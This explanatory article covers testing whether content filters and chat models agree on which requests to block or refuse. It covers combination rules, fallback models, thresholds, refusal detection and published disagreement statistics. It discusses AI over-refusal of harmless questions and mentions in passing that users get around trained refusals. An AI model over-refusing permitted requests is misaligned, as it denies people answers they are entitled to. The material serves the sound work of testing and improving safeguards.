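# Testing whether AI safety components agree: content filters and chat models

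## Why does an AI system have both a filter and a model that refuses?

A chat model is a language model that answers users' messages, and developers usually train it to refuse some of them. Many products add a content filter, a separate classifier that sorts text into acceptable and harmful. The filter is often a smaller language model, but it doesn't write answers. An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the chat model's response. A filter's verdict is to allow or block the text, and a chat model's is to answer or refuse. These verdicts differ on some requests, and developers can search for such requests before they release a product.

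Developers use both safeguards because each does something the other cannot. Training shapes what the chat model writes, but changing that behavior requires more training, and determined users sometimes get around it. Filters act as a barrier to harmful output but "don't directly influence the model's behavior", according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Because filters are separate from the model, developers can attach the IBM filters presented in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) to any language model. A company can also filter a model it did not build. Google Cloud, for example, runs its own classifier for child abuse images on requests to the Anthropic models it hosts, in addition to the filters Anthropic supplies.

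### One request through the system

A parent or a nurse might ask a general-purpose assistant how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day and what the signs of an overdose are. The question is harmless, but it mentions overdose, which filters check for as a form of self-harm.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service runs classifiers on both the prompt and the response. If the input filter flags the paracetamol question, the service returns an error instead of an answer. If the question passes, the chat model writes an answer or a refusal, and the output filter classifies that text. The service withholds a flagged response, or stops partway if it is already streaming the text. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the only notice is an error message in the response data.

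Every system with both a filter and a model that refuses needs a combination rule, which turns their separate verdicts into one action. In Microsoft's arrangement, the user gets an answer only if the input filter, the chat model and the output filter all allow it. If each of the three wrongly rejects 2% of permitted questions, the system rejects 2% of them when the errors fall on the same questions, and up to 6% when they fall on different ones. In return, a harmful request succeeds only in a joint miss, when all three components let it through.

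OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores for the prompt and the response along with the response itself. The chat model generates as usual, and the developer's own code decides what the user sees. This helps testers because they can compare the scores with the model's response to the same request. When an input filter blocks a request outright, nobody sees whether the chat model would have answered, so a tester has to run the two components separately to find disagreements.

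A system can also hand the request to another model, known as a fallback model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* is the developer guide to such a system, which covers most of the Claude models of 2026. Safety classifiers can decline a request before the model has written anything, or midway through its response. The refusal usually carries a policy category:

- cybersecurity harm
- biological harm
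- help with building competing AI models
- attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning
- a remainder called general harms

If the developer chooses the default fallback setting, the service reruns the request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category. The developer can instead list up to three models, which the service tries in order. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and in those the request stays refused. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it.

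The fallback model has its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a request switched from Opus 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8 can be blocked again there.

This makes test results harder to record and interpret. If a filter blocks a request and a weaker model then answers it, the tester must have decided beforehand whether to count that as allow or block. For roughly an hour after a fallback, Anthropic tries to send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, so a tester who puts ten variants of a question into one conversation may reach the intended model only once. It can also be hard to tell whether a classifier or the chat model refused. Anthropic notes in a billing guide that both kinds of refusal have the same stop reason, and that the category field identifies the classifier but can be empty.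 The UK's AI Security Institute has adapted its testing software, Inspect, to record which model served each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

OpenAI has used more than one arrangement within a year. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using classifiers to reroute high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. For some of the later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an additional check, which can delay the response, before showing or withholding it. The user may retry on a faster, less capable model, but the system does not switch silently.

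### Where each verdict comes from

Developers build a filter from labelled examples and a list of harm categories. Padhi and colleagues had people label 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Three people labelled each pair, marking the prompt and the response as safe or unsafe and choosing a category such as violence or profanity. They sometimes disagreed, so the team combined their labels in two ways. The "strict" method counted a prompt as unsafe if at least two of the three people labelled it unsafe, and the "relaxed" method required only one. The team added machine-written examples and trained a language model to answer yes or no when asked whether a message is harmful under a given definition. The filter's score is the relative probability of "yes".

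A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write this as a formula, where *y* is the text, *S*(*y*) its risk score and *τ* the threshold:

*G*(*y*) = *y* if *S*(*y*) ≤ *τ*; otherwise nothing.

Changing *τ* requires no retraining. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a platform for running filters, the deployer can set it anywhere between 0 and 1, separately for each request. Microsoft's filter instead grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity and, according to Microsoft, blocks medium and high by default.

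A chat model has no such setting. Its developer trains it on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline, and it responds in free text, which may be a flat refusal, a helpline number, or a partial answer with a warning. The text also varies from run to run. Kuamr and colleagues treat a response as a random draw from a probability distribution, so the paracetamol question could get an answer once and a refusal the next time. Before comparing a chat model with a filter, a tester needs a way to classify each response as an answer or a refusal.

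Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, separate that job from the two that people usually associate with filters. Their guard model *G* takes a prompt *X* and the chat model's response *S* and returns three labels:

(*prompt label*, *response label*, *refusal label*) = *G*(*X*, *S*)

The prompt label is harmful or unharmful, and so is the response label; the refusal label is refusal or compliance. The team scored each task separately with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls both when a filter misses cases and when it raises false alarms. These are some of the averages that Liu and colleagues report:

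| Filter | Is the prompt harmful? | Is the response harmful? | Did the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive 7B | 72.99 | 62.79 | 44.21 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 |

Newer filters exist, so the ranking matters less than the differences within each row. Aegis Guard Defensive does acceptably on prompts but badly on refusals. WildGuard, whose developers trained it for all three tasks, does best on refusals.

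An input filter addresses the first question in the table and an output filter the second. A chat model addresses neither directly; it writes a reply, and the third label records what kind of reply it is. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a filter from Alibaba whose policy sets different standards for inputs and outputs. An input can count as harmful because it raises a potentially harmful topic, while an output counts as harmful if it delivers harmful information or advice. Under these standards, an input filter could flag a prompt about overdoses while an output filter passes a careful reply to it, and both verdicts could be correct. Conversely, OpenAI warns that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it declines to provide.

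### Why the verdicts differ

Even when two components address the same question, they may apply different policies. Within its self-harm category, Microsoft rates medical text and first-aid tips as safe, and rates text that seeks instructions for self-harm as medium, which the default setting blocks. The paracetamol question, about when a common painkiller becomes toxic, should be rated safe, though it shares several words with a request for self-harm instructions. Anthropic divides requests differently. Opus 5.5 answers everyday health questions, while dual-use requests in toxicology, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful applications, fall back to Opus 5. The paracetamol question is an everyday health question, but it is close to dual-use toxicology.

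The Qwen Team's results for Qwen3Guard, a filter tested without a chat model, show how much policy alone can affect measured accuracy. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the largest version scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The same model produced all four scores, and which mode looked more accurate depended on whose labels were used to score it.

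Training data also affects verdicts. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, compared with an even mix of safe and unsafe ones, made its filter label some borderline test items safe instead of unsafe. If a filter's training set mentioned paracetamol mainly in conversations about suicide, and the chat model's mainly in pharmacy advice, the filter would probably lean towards flagging the example question and the chat model towards answering it. Kumar and colleagues give medical and legal discussion as typical cases where a filter raises a false alarm because harmless text superficially resembles harmful text. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they compared, so their rankings call for caution, but this explanation does not depend on the rankings.

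Changing the filter's threshold can create or remove a disagreement even if neither model changes. Suppose the filter gives the paracetamol question a score of 0.4 and the chat model answers it. At a threshold of 0.3 the filter blocks the question, so the two disagree, but at 0.5 it lets the question through and they agree. The effect of a threshold can also change over time. OpenAI tells developers that rules based on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. Threshold labels can also be confusing. Microsoft labels its "Low" setting the least restrictive, but according to the company's own description, that setting flags everything of low severity or above, and so flags the most. A deployer who relied on the label would make the filter stricter when trying to loosen it.

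The filter and the chat model may also receive different inputs. If a hospital tells its chat model, in standing instructions, that all users are nurses, a filter that reads only the latest message won't have that information. A filter can also check more than what the user typed. Anthropic runs its checks on everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and search results, so an old document could trigger a block on a new question. OpenAI's moderation covers the inputs and outputs of the tools a chat model uses, but not the tools' names and descriptions, which the chat model does receive.

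Some checks depend on an account's earlier requests. After an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on all its requests to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The answer to the paracetamol question could then be delayed because of what the same person asked last week. A test that sends single prompts from a fresh account would never reproduce this delay.

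### Testing without an answer key

A tester can't call any of these verdicts wrong without knowing the right one. Software engineers call the source of the right answer a test oracle, and the lack of one that is reliable and easy to obtain is the test oracle problem. The usual oracle for content filters is a set of human labels, which costs money and contains mistakes.

Liu and colleagues give some idea of how many labels are wrong. They took cases where their filter disagreed with the labels of published test sets and asked three annotators to label them again. On harmful prompts, the corrected labels raised the F1 of their largest model from 81.09 to 89.92. That gain probably overstates the errors in the original labels, since the annotators saw the filter's verdicts and explanations and reviewed cases that had been counted as the filter's mistakes. LLaMA Guard 3 gained less than one point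 from the same corrections. Still, a test set is an unreliable standard if correcting its labels can change a score by as much as it did for Liu and colleagues' model.

People who test compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a machine can run, faced the same difficulty earlier. They generate so many random programs that no human can work out what each one should print. Differential testing avoids this problem by giving the same program to two compilers and comparing the results, as the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) explains. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and nobody needs to know the correct result in advance.

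The same idea applies to a filter and a chat model. A developer can send both of them 100,000 unlabelled prompts and pay people to review only those on which the verdicts differ. The saving depends on how often the two disagree. The method misses errors that both make, and it doesn't show which one is wrong when they disagree.

Differential testing has conditions that compilers meet more easily than a filter and a chat model do. *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison* (2022) gives two: the tools must overlap substantially in what they do, and the one used as the reference must be reasonably good. The tester must also compare the right thing, which for compilers is generally what the translated programs do when they run, since two correct translations can look quite different. To compare a filter with a chat model, the tester has to reduce a score and a paragraph of text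 to the same pair of options.

Compilers for the same language are also meant to follow a written standard, but they can differ without either being wrong. *Compiler Testing* (Cadar and Donaldson, 2016) makes this exception for programs that rely on behaviour the standard leaves undefined. Safety policies have similar gaps. Suppose nobody has decided whether the assistant may say how much paracetamol is dangerous. If the filter blocks the question and the chat model answers it, the mismatch exposes a gap in the policy, and retraining either of them would not close it.

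## What counts as a conflict between the two?

A filter and a chat model conflict on an input when their verdicts cannot both be right under the same policy. To find out which is wrong, a tester needs to know whether the filter allows or blocks the request, whether the chat model answers or refuses it, and whether the policy permits or forbids it, which makes eight possible combinations. The table assumes an input filter and a system that blocks a request if either the filter blocks it or the chat model refuses it.

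| Policy | Filter | Chat model | Which is wrong? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Allows | Answers | Neither | The answer |
| Permits | Allows | Refuses | Chat model | The model's refusal |
| Permits | Blocks | Answers | Filter | A block notice |
| Permits | Blocks | Refuses | Both | A block notice |
| Forbids | Allows | Answers | Both | A harmful answer |
| Forbids | Allows | Refuses | Filter | The model's refusal |
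| Forbids | Blocks | Answers | Chat model | A block notice |
| Forbids | Blocks | Refuses | Neither | A block notice |

Suppose the policy permits the paracetamol question from the previous section. If both components allow it, the user gets an answer. If only the chat model refuses, the user reads a refusal in the model's own words. If only the filter blocks it, the user gets an error or a standard notice. If both reject it, the user sees the same notice, and a test that looks for differences finds nothing, even though both components have over-refused, meaning they rejected a request the policy allows. A developer can't tell from a user's complaint about a block notice whether the chat model also needs repair.

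Suppose someone asks for help poisoning a relative, which the policy forbids. If both components allow the request, both have failed and the user gets a harmful answer. If only the chat model rejects it, the user sees an ordinary refusal and nobody notices that the filter failed. If only the filter rejects it, the block hides the chat model's failure, which will matter if someone later loosens the filter. If both reject it, the system is working as intended.

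Under this combination rule, a disagreement over a permitted request always leaves the user without an answer. A disagreement over a forbidden request does no immediate harm, but it means only one safeguard worked. If an answer were blocked only when both components objected, users would receive the answers that only the filter blocks, but they still wouldn't get an answer when the chat model refuses.

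Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measured how often a system rejects harmless prompts and answers harmful ones when either the chat model or a filter can block a request. They paired a small chat model, trained to refuse harmful requests, with several filters that checked both prompts and replies. On its own, the model refused 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts. With the Aegis Guard Defensive filter added, the system rejected 16.8%, so the filter blocked roughly one in six harmless prompts that the model would have answered. The share of 2,000 harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 2.3% to 0.9%, which both the model and the filter missed. With the team's own filter, WildGuard, the system answered 0.7% of the harmful prompts and rejected only 1.7% of the harmless ones. WildGuard probably had an advantage, because the test prompts came from the same project as the method that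 produced much of its training data. All the prompts, including the harmless ones, imitated attempts to get around safeguards, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

### Differences that are not conflicts

The table works only if both verdicts are about whether the system should serve the request. Many mismatches come from comparing verdicts on different things. If someone who wants to overdose asks how much paracetamol it would take, an input filter can rightly label the prompt harmful, while a reply that gives a helpline number and no dose is rightly labelled harmless. The refusal label, one of three that Liu and colleagues define, is the one to compare with the input filter's verdict.

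A harmless reply also doesn't show whether the model refused or answered. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program. A correct answer would be harmless, and so would a refusal that mistook the question for one about violence.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) show in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* how large the resulting error can be. They trained several versions of a chat model and tested them on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set built to expose over-refusal. For one version, a search for typical refusal phrases gave an over-refusal rate of 36.0%, while Llama Guard 3, a filter that labels content safe or unsafe, gave a rate of 0.0%. Declining a harmless question is not harmful, so the filter should label those refusals safe.

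An output filter has to be compared differently. It conflicts with the chat model when it blocks an answer that the model gave. If the model refuses and the filter lets the refusal through, the verdicts are "refuse" and "allow", but both components have worked correctly.

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as lacking the tools to open an attachment or needing more information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate kinds of refusal from safety refusals. A filter has no reason to block such requests, so a tester who counts these refusals as conflicts will have reviewers looking for faults that don't exist.

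Some replies fall between answering and refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 chat models on 200 harmful prompts and found that 39% of the refusals supplied a safer alternative, such as general information or other resources. A policy may call for that kind of reply. The request is then neither simply permitted nor simply forbidden, so the tester has to decide before the test whether a safer alternative counts as an answer. The tester also has to decide in advance how to treat requests the policy doesn't cover.

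### Counting disagreements

The disagreement rate is the share of test inputs on which the two verdicts differ, whether or not the difference is an error. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 prompts to both components. The filter blocks 300, the chat model refuses 400, and 200 prompts are in both groups:

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Filter allows | 200 | 9,500 | 9,700 |
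| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The verdicts differ on 300 prompts, a disagreement rate of 3%. Most of the 97% agreement comes from ordinary prompts that almost any filter would allow. Even a filter that never blocked anything would agree with this chat model on 96% of the prompts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

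κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

To get *p*ₑ, imagine that the filter blocks a random 3% of prompts and the chat model refuses an unrelated 4%. They would both reject 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.12% of the prompts and both accept 0.97 × 0.96 = 93.12%, so chance agreement is 93.24%. Then:

κ = (0.97 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.0376 / 0.0676 ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The filter that never blocks scores 0, despite its 96% agreement.

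Neither number shows which component rejects more prompts, but the counts do. Half of the prompts that the chat model refuses pass the filter (200 of 400), and the model would answer a third of the prompts that the filter blocks (100 of 300). The counts don't show which component is wrong about the 200 prompts that only the model refuses, because that depends on the policy. If the policy forbids all 200, the filter is missing half of what the model catches and needs to block more. If the policy permits them all, the model is over-refusing and needs to refuse less.

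Someone therefore has to read the 300 disagreements and decide what the policy requires. That judgment may be harder than deciding what the chat model did. Rao and colleagues had three people label each of 1,725 prompts and replies, and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a related statistic for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.72 on whether the reply was a refusal and 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful.

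### Turning a reply into a verdict

To count the 400 refusals in the example, the tester must be able to recognise a refusal. The usual methods, according to *Measuring What Matters*, are searching for phrases such as "I cannot", running a classifier trained on refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model. Testers can also combine these methods. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a phrase search identified about 72% of replies as refusals, and a language model then classified the rest.

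Joad and colleagues compared two of these methods with human labels. They collected replies to all 450 XSTest prompts (the 250 harmless ones and 200 unsafe ones), and three of the researchers labelled each reply. On the 401 replies where the human labels agreed, the WildGuard classifier matched those labels 96.3% of the time (kappa 0.93), and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80).

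Those figures leave out the replies that people found hardest to label. On the full set, WildGuard's agreement with the majority label fell to 89.5%. In one disputed case, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the chat model asked what food the friend liked. In another, the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information about bed bugs. WildGuard labelled both replies as refusals. An input filter would presumably allow both questions, so each would be counted as a conflict.

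Phrase matching can do much worse than 90%. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports testing a list of 31 common refusal phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. The list correctly classified 77.5% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.54. It missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly, but it mislabelled only 4 of 106 answers as refusals.

Lists of refusal phrases also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. A list that relies on "I'm sorry" will miss most of the newer models' refusals unless they contain another listed phrase.

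Language models used to label replies seem to err in the other direction. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and it matched the human labels on 95 of 100. But in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a pair of model judges disagreed with a human reader on 8 of 89 replies, and in 7 of those the judges labelled the reply a refusal while the human labelled it compliance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a panel of three judges matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies, and all five errors were answers labelled as refusals. These samples are small, and the first deliberately included many difficult replies, so the direction of the errors is more informative than their frequency.

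Each kind of error produces its own false conflicts. In the example of 10,000 prompts, suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of the 9,600 answers (96) as refusals. The filter allows nearly all of the prompts that led to those answers, so the errors add about 95 false disagreements to the 300 real ones.

Suppose instead that a phrase list misses 44% of refusals, about the rate in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, and makes no other errors. Of the 200 prompts that both components reject, about 87 will look as if the chat model answered them, creating false disagreements. Of the 200 that only the chat model refuses, about 87 will also look like answers, hiding real disagreements. The total stays at 300, a disagreement rate of 3%, but the chat model seems far too permissive compared with the filter.

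Even a reader who makes no mistakes needs a rule for classifying mixed replies. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* counts a warning followed by the requested information as a partial refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a written rule that counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and a separate "ambiguous" label for replies that only ask for clarification. Li and colleagues also classify replies by the content they provide, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do what the user asked. Classifying by content is more useful for a comparison with a filter, since the user gets the content with or without a disclaimer.

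Two kinds of output need to be handled before any of these methods will work. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Nguyen and colleagues removed that text before looking for refusals. Services may also return an error because their own filter blocked the prompt, which happened in 2% of Li and colleagues' cases. A tester who records that error as a refusal wrongly attributes the filter's decision to the chat model.

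### When the chat model refuses only sometimes

A filter that calculates a score from fixed probabilities should give nearly the same verdict each time it processes the same prompt, but a chat model's verdict can change between runs. A conflict can therefore appear or disappear when the tester repeats the test.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently four small chat models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, responded to the same harmful prompt. Each model received each of 876 prompts 20 times, at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the wording is. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Part of this variation comes from the middle category. The average across the models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when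 partial replies counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often the label from fewer runs matched the majority label from all 20. The labels matched for 92.5% of prompts with one run, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten. One run matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. The 7.5% error from using one run instead of 20 is more than twice the total disagreement rate in the example above. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests than Larsen's prompts, so the error there would probably be smaller. The study doesn't cover larger models, or harmless prompts that a model occasionally refuses.

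The variation was also concentrated in certain topics. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning no label applied to 16 or more of a prompt's 20 replies. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. A tester with a limited budget could run every prompt once or twice, then do further runs only for topics where the verdict changes.

Some of the apparent variation comes from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B produced exactly the same reply five times at the lowest temperature, but the judge gave those identical replies different labels on 9 of the prompts. Larsen also had a second judge label the replies of two models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 replies, but on 940 of them one judge labeled the reply a refusal and the other labeled it full compliance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62. Phrase matching reached 0.80 in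 Joad and colleagues' test with nearly the same raw agreement, but most of Larsen's replies were refusals, so two judges would often agree by chance.

How many runs a tester needs depends on what the test is meant to find. If a chat model refuses a prompt with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the chat model refuses the paracetamol question one time in ten. A single run then has a 10% chance of showing a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses eight runs, which have a 57% chance of showing at least one refusal. With 20 runs, the chance is 88%.

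Taking the majority verdict makes results more stable but can hide conflicts that appear in only some runs. If the model refuses the paracetamol question in 2 of 20 runs, the majority verdict is "answer", which matches a filter that allows the question, even though the model will refuse a tenth of the people who ask. If the model refuses a forbidden request in 19 of 20 runs, the majority verdict is "refuse", even though one user in 20 would get a harmful answer if the filter also let the request through. Recording the refusal rate for each prompt shows both cases, and an automated search for conflicts can also use that rate.

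## How often do safety components disagree, and about what?

Measured rates of disagreement vary too widely for a single figure to be useful. In tests on harmless prompts, adding a filter to a chat model has caused anything from almost no extra rejections to the rejection of every prompt. The result depends on the filter, how closely the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and what the study counts as a disagreement. Some of the largest comparisons involve two filters, since a tester can run both on the same text and get comparable verdicts. Fewer studies compare a filter with a chat model's actual behavior.

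### Filters compared with each other

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran seven classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. They chose sentences that mention people's gender or regional origin. Four of the classifiers are training-data filters, which developers use to remove unwanted text before they train a model: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two trained detectors of toxic or abusive language. The other three, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, are filters for prompts and responses. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

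| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.604 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.301 |
| List of sexual terms and Qwen3Guard | 0.504 |
| List of sexual terms and MD-Judge | 0.498 |
| List of sexual terms and Llama Guard 3 | 0.249 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with each other. Both agreed more with a simple list of sexual terms, which ignores context, than with Llama Guard 3.

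One reason is that the three filters target different kinds of content. On the 257,210 sentences that none of the training-data filters flagged, 69% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. For MD-Judge, 75% fell under "representation and toxicity", which includes hateful language. Qwen3Guard's verdicts mostly concerned non-violent crime, politically sensitive topics, sexual content and unethical acts. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, so a sentence that breaks Meta's privacy rule may not break any of MD-Judge's rules. The filters can therefore differ without conflicting, because each verdict can be right under its own policy.

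The filters also differ in strictness. Among sentences that mention men and that at least one training-data filter flagged, Llama Guard 3 labelled 19.4% unsafe and Qwen3Guard 42.1%. Even if Qwen3Guard had flagged every sentence that Llama Guard 3 did, the two would still have differed on 22.7% of these sentences, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.50. Qwen3Guard's rate is higher partly because the team counted its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

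Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences flagged by the three prompt-and-response filters and 88.5% of those flagged by the training-data filters. These percentages don't measure the filters' error rates, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the classifiers disagreed, and these are probably harder to judge than the rest. The students were also deciding what text to keep in a collection, not what an assistant should say. They disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions (kappa 0.46).

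One of the 500 sentences described scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it. A toxicity detector flagged the sentence, Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial, and Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge rated it safe. One student wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts might need the information.

All of these figures come from web sentences rather than chat requests, and a filter built to judge user requests may behave differently on a line from an advertisement. The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent, since the flagged and unflagged subsets total 329,869 sentences but the combined set has 308,308. The exact kappas are therefore somewhat uncertain, although MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also agreed well (0.651) on the flagged subset alone.

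### Filters and chat models as judges of hate speech

A tester can compare a chat model directly with a filter by asking the chat model to act as a classifier. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) did this with more than 1.3 million sentences assembled from templates. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, insulted the group and sometimes called for action against it. The same insults and calls to action appeared with every group, so any difference in a system's average score between two groups must come from the groups' names.

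Three of the seven systems were dedicated filters: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API. The other four were chat models of the time, which the researchers asked to rate each sentence for hate speech. Average scores on the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's filter, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages for two of the groups, from six of the systems:

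| System | Hostile to "Christians" | Hostile to "woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's filter | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's filter | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 (chat model) | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chat model) | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 |

OpenAI's filter scored the sentences about Christians much higher than GPT-4o did, and the sentences about "woke people" slightly lower. A single threshold change would not make the company's filter and chat model agree on both groups.

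The same score can lead to different verdicts. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's filter flags text that scores above about 0.40, while Mistral's flags text above 0.629, so a score of 0.5 means "block" from OpenAI's filter and "allow" from Mistral's. The average score of 0.417 for "woke people" is close to OpenAI's threshold, and that filter's scores varied widely, so it probably flagged some of those sentences and passed others. The chat models had no fixed threshold. The score at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched from "not hate speech" to "hate speech" depended on the group.

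The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences that contained a slur, such as one that calls a group "great people" but uses an offensive name for it. For anti-Black slurs, average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 0.018 and 0.142 with OpenAI's filter. Praise for white nationalists scored above 0.99 with Mistral's filter and 0.02 with OpenAI's. The researchers attribute these differences to some systems reacting mainly to the slur or the group's name and others to the sentiment of the whole sentence. Which approach is right depends on the policy, and a policy that simply forbids "hate speech" isn't specific enough to settle the question.

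None of this shows which requests the chat models would refuse. A model might rate a sentence as hateful and still translate it for a historian. Mistral Large, the fourth chat model, often refused even to rate sentences containing slurs, though the task was legitimate. The sentences are also artificial and only in English, and the chat models date from 2024.

### Filters compared with a chat model's replies

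In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) compared filters with the replies of two chat models that accept images and text, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. Five language models voted on whether each reply was harmful. Li and Zhan then counted how often each filter would have blocked a harmless reply. In a separate test, they used the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, the over-refusal test set, and generated a matching image for each.

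| Filter | Safe replies blocked, LLaVA | Safe replies blocked, Qwen | XSTest prompts blocked, LLaVA | XSTest prompts blocked, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetector | 71% | 62% | 74% | 100% |
| LoD | 63% | 64% | 88% | 100% |
| ProGuard | 65% | 69% | 78% | 78% |
| LoD, retrained | 11% | 13% | 71% | 100% |
| OutGuard | 7% | 6% | 58% | 63% |

The very high rates in the first two columns overstate conflict because they include cases in which the filter and the chat model agree. Much of the main test consists of harmful requests, and a safe reply to a harmful request is often a refusal. If the filter blocks a request that the model also refuses, both have correctly rejected it. Li and Zhan still count the block as an error because the model's own refusal, or its warning about the law, would have done no harm and might have helped the user more than a block notice.

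The two versions of LoD show how much this definition matters. The original LoD classifies whether the input is an attack. Li and Zhan retrained it to predict whether the reply would be harmful, using the same data and labels as for OutGuard, their own filter. The share of safe replies it blocked fell from 63% to 11% with LLaVA, while the share of harmful replies it let through rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. Much of the apparent disagreement arose because the original LoD classified inputs but was scored on replies.

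Retraining helped much less with XSTest, where every prompt is harmless, so any block is an error. With Qwen 3.5, the retrained LoD blocked all 250 prompts, although it had blocked only 13% of safe replies in the main test. OutGuard, which did best, still blocked more than half. Harmless questions that sound dangerous therefore reveal real conflicts more reliably than a mixture of harmless and harmful requests.

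These percentages probably overstate what a commercial product would show. All of the filters come from research projects, and several read the chat model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. A filter from another company usually couldn't read them. Li and Zhan were also testing their own method against its rivals. A sixth filter, QGuard, blocked every input in every test, which suggests its settings didn't suit the task. By contrast, the Aegis filter blocked only about one in six harmless prompts in Rao and colleagues' test of a text-only chat model.

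### Television scripts

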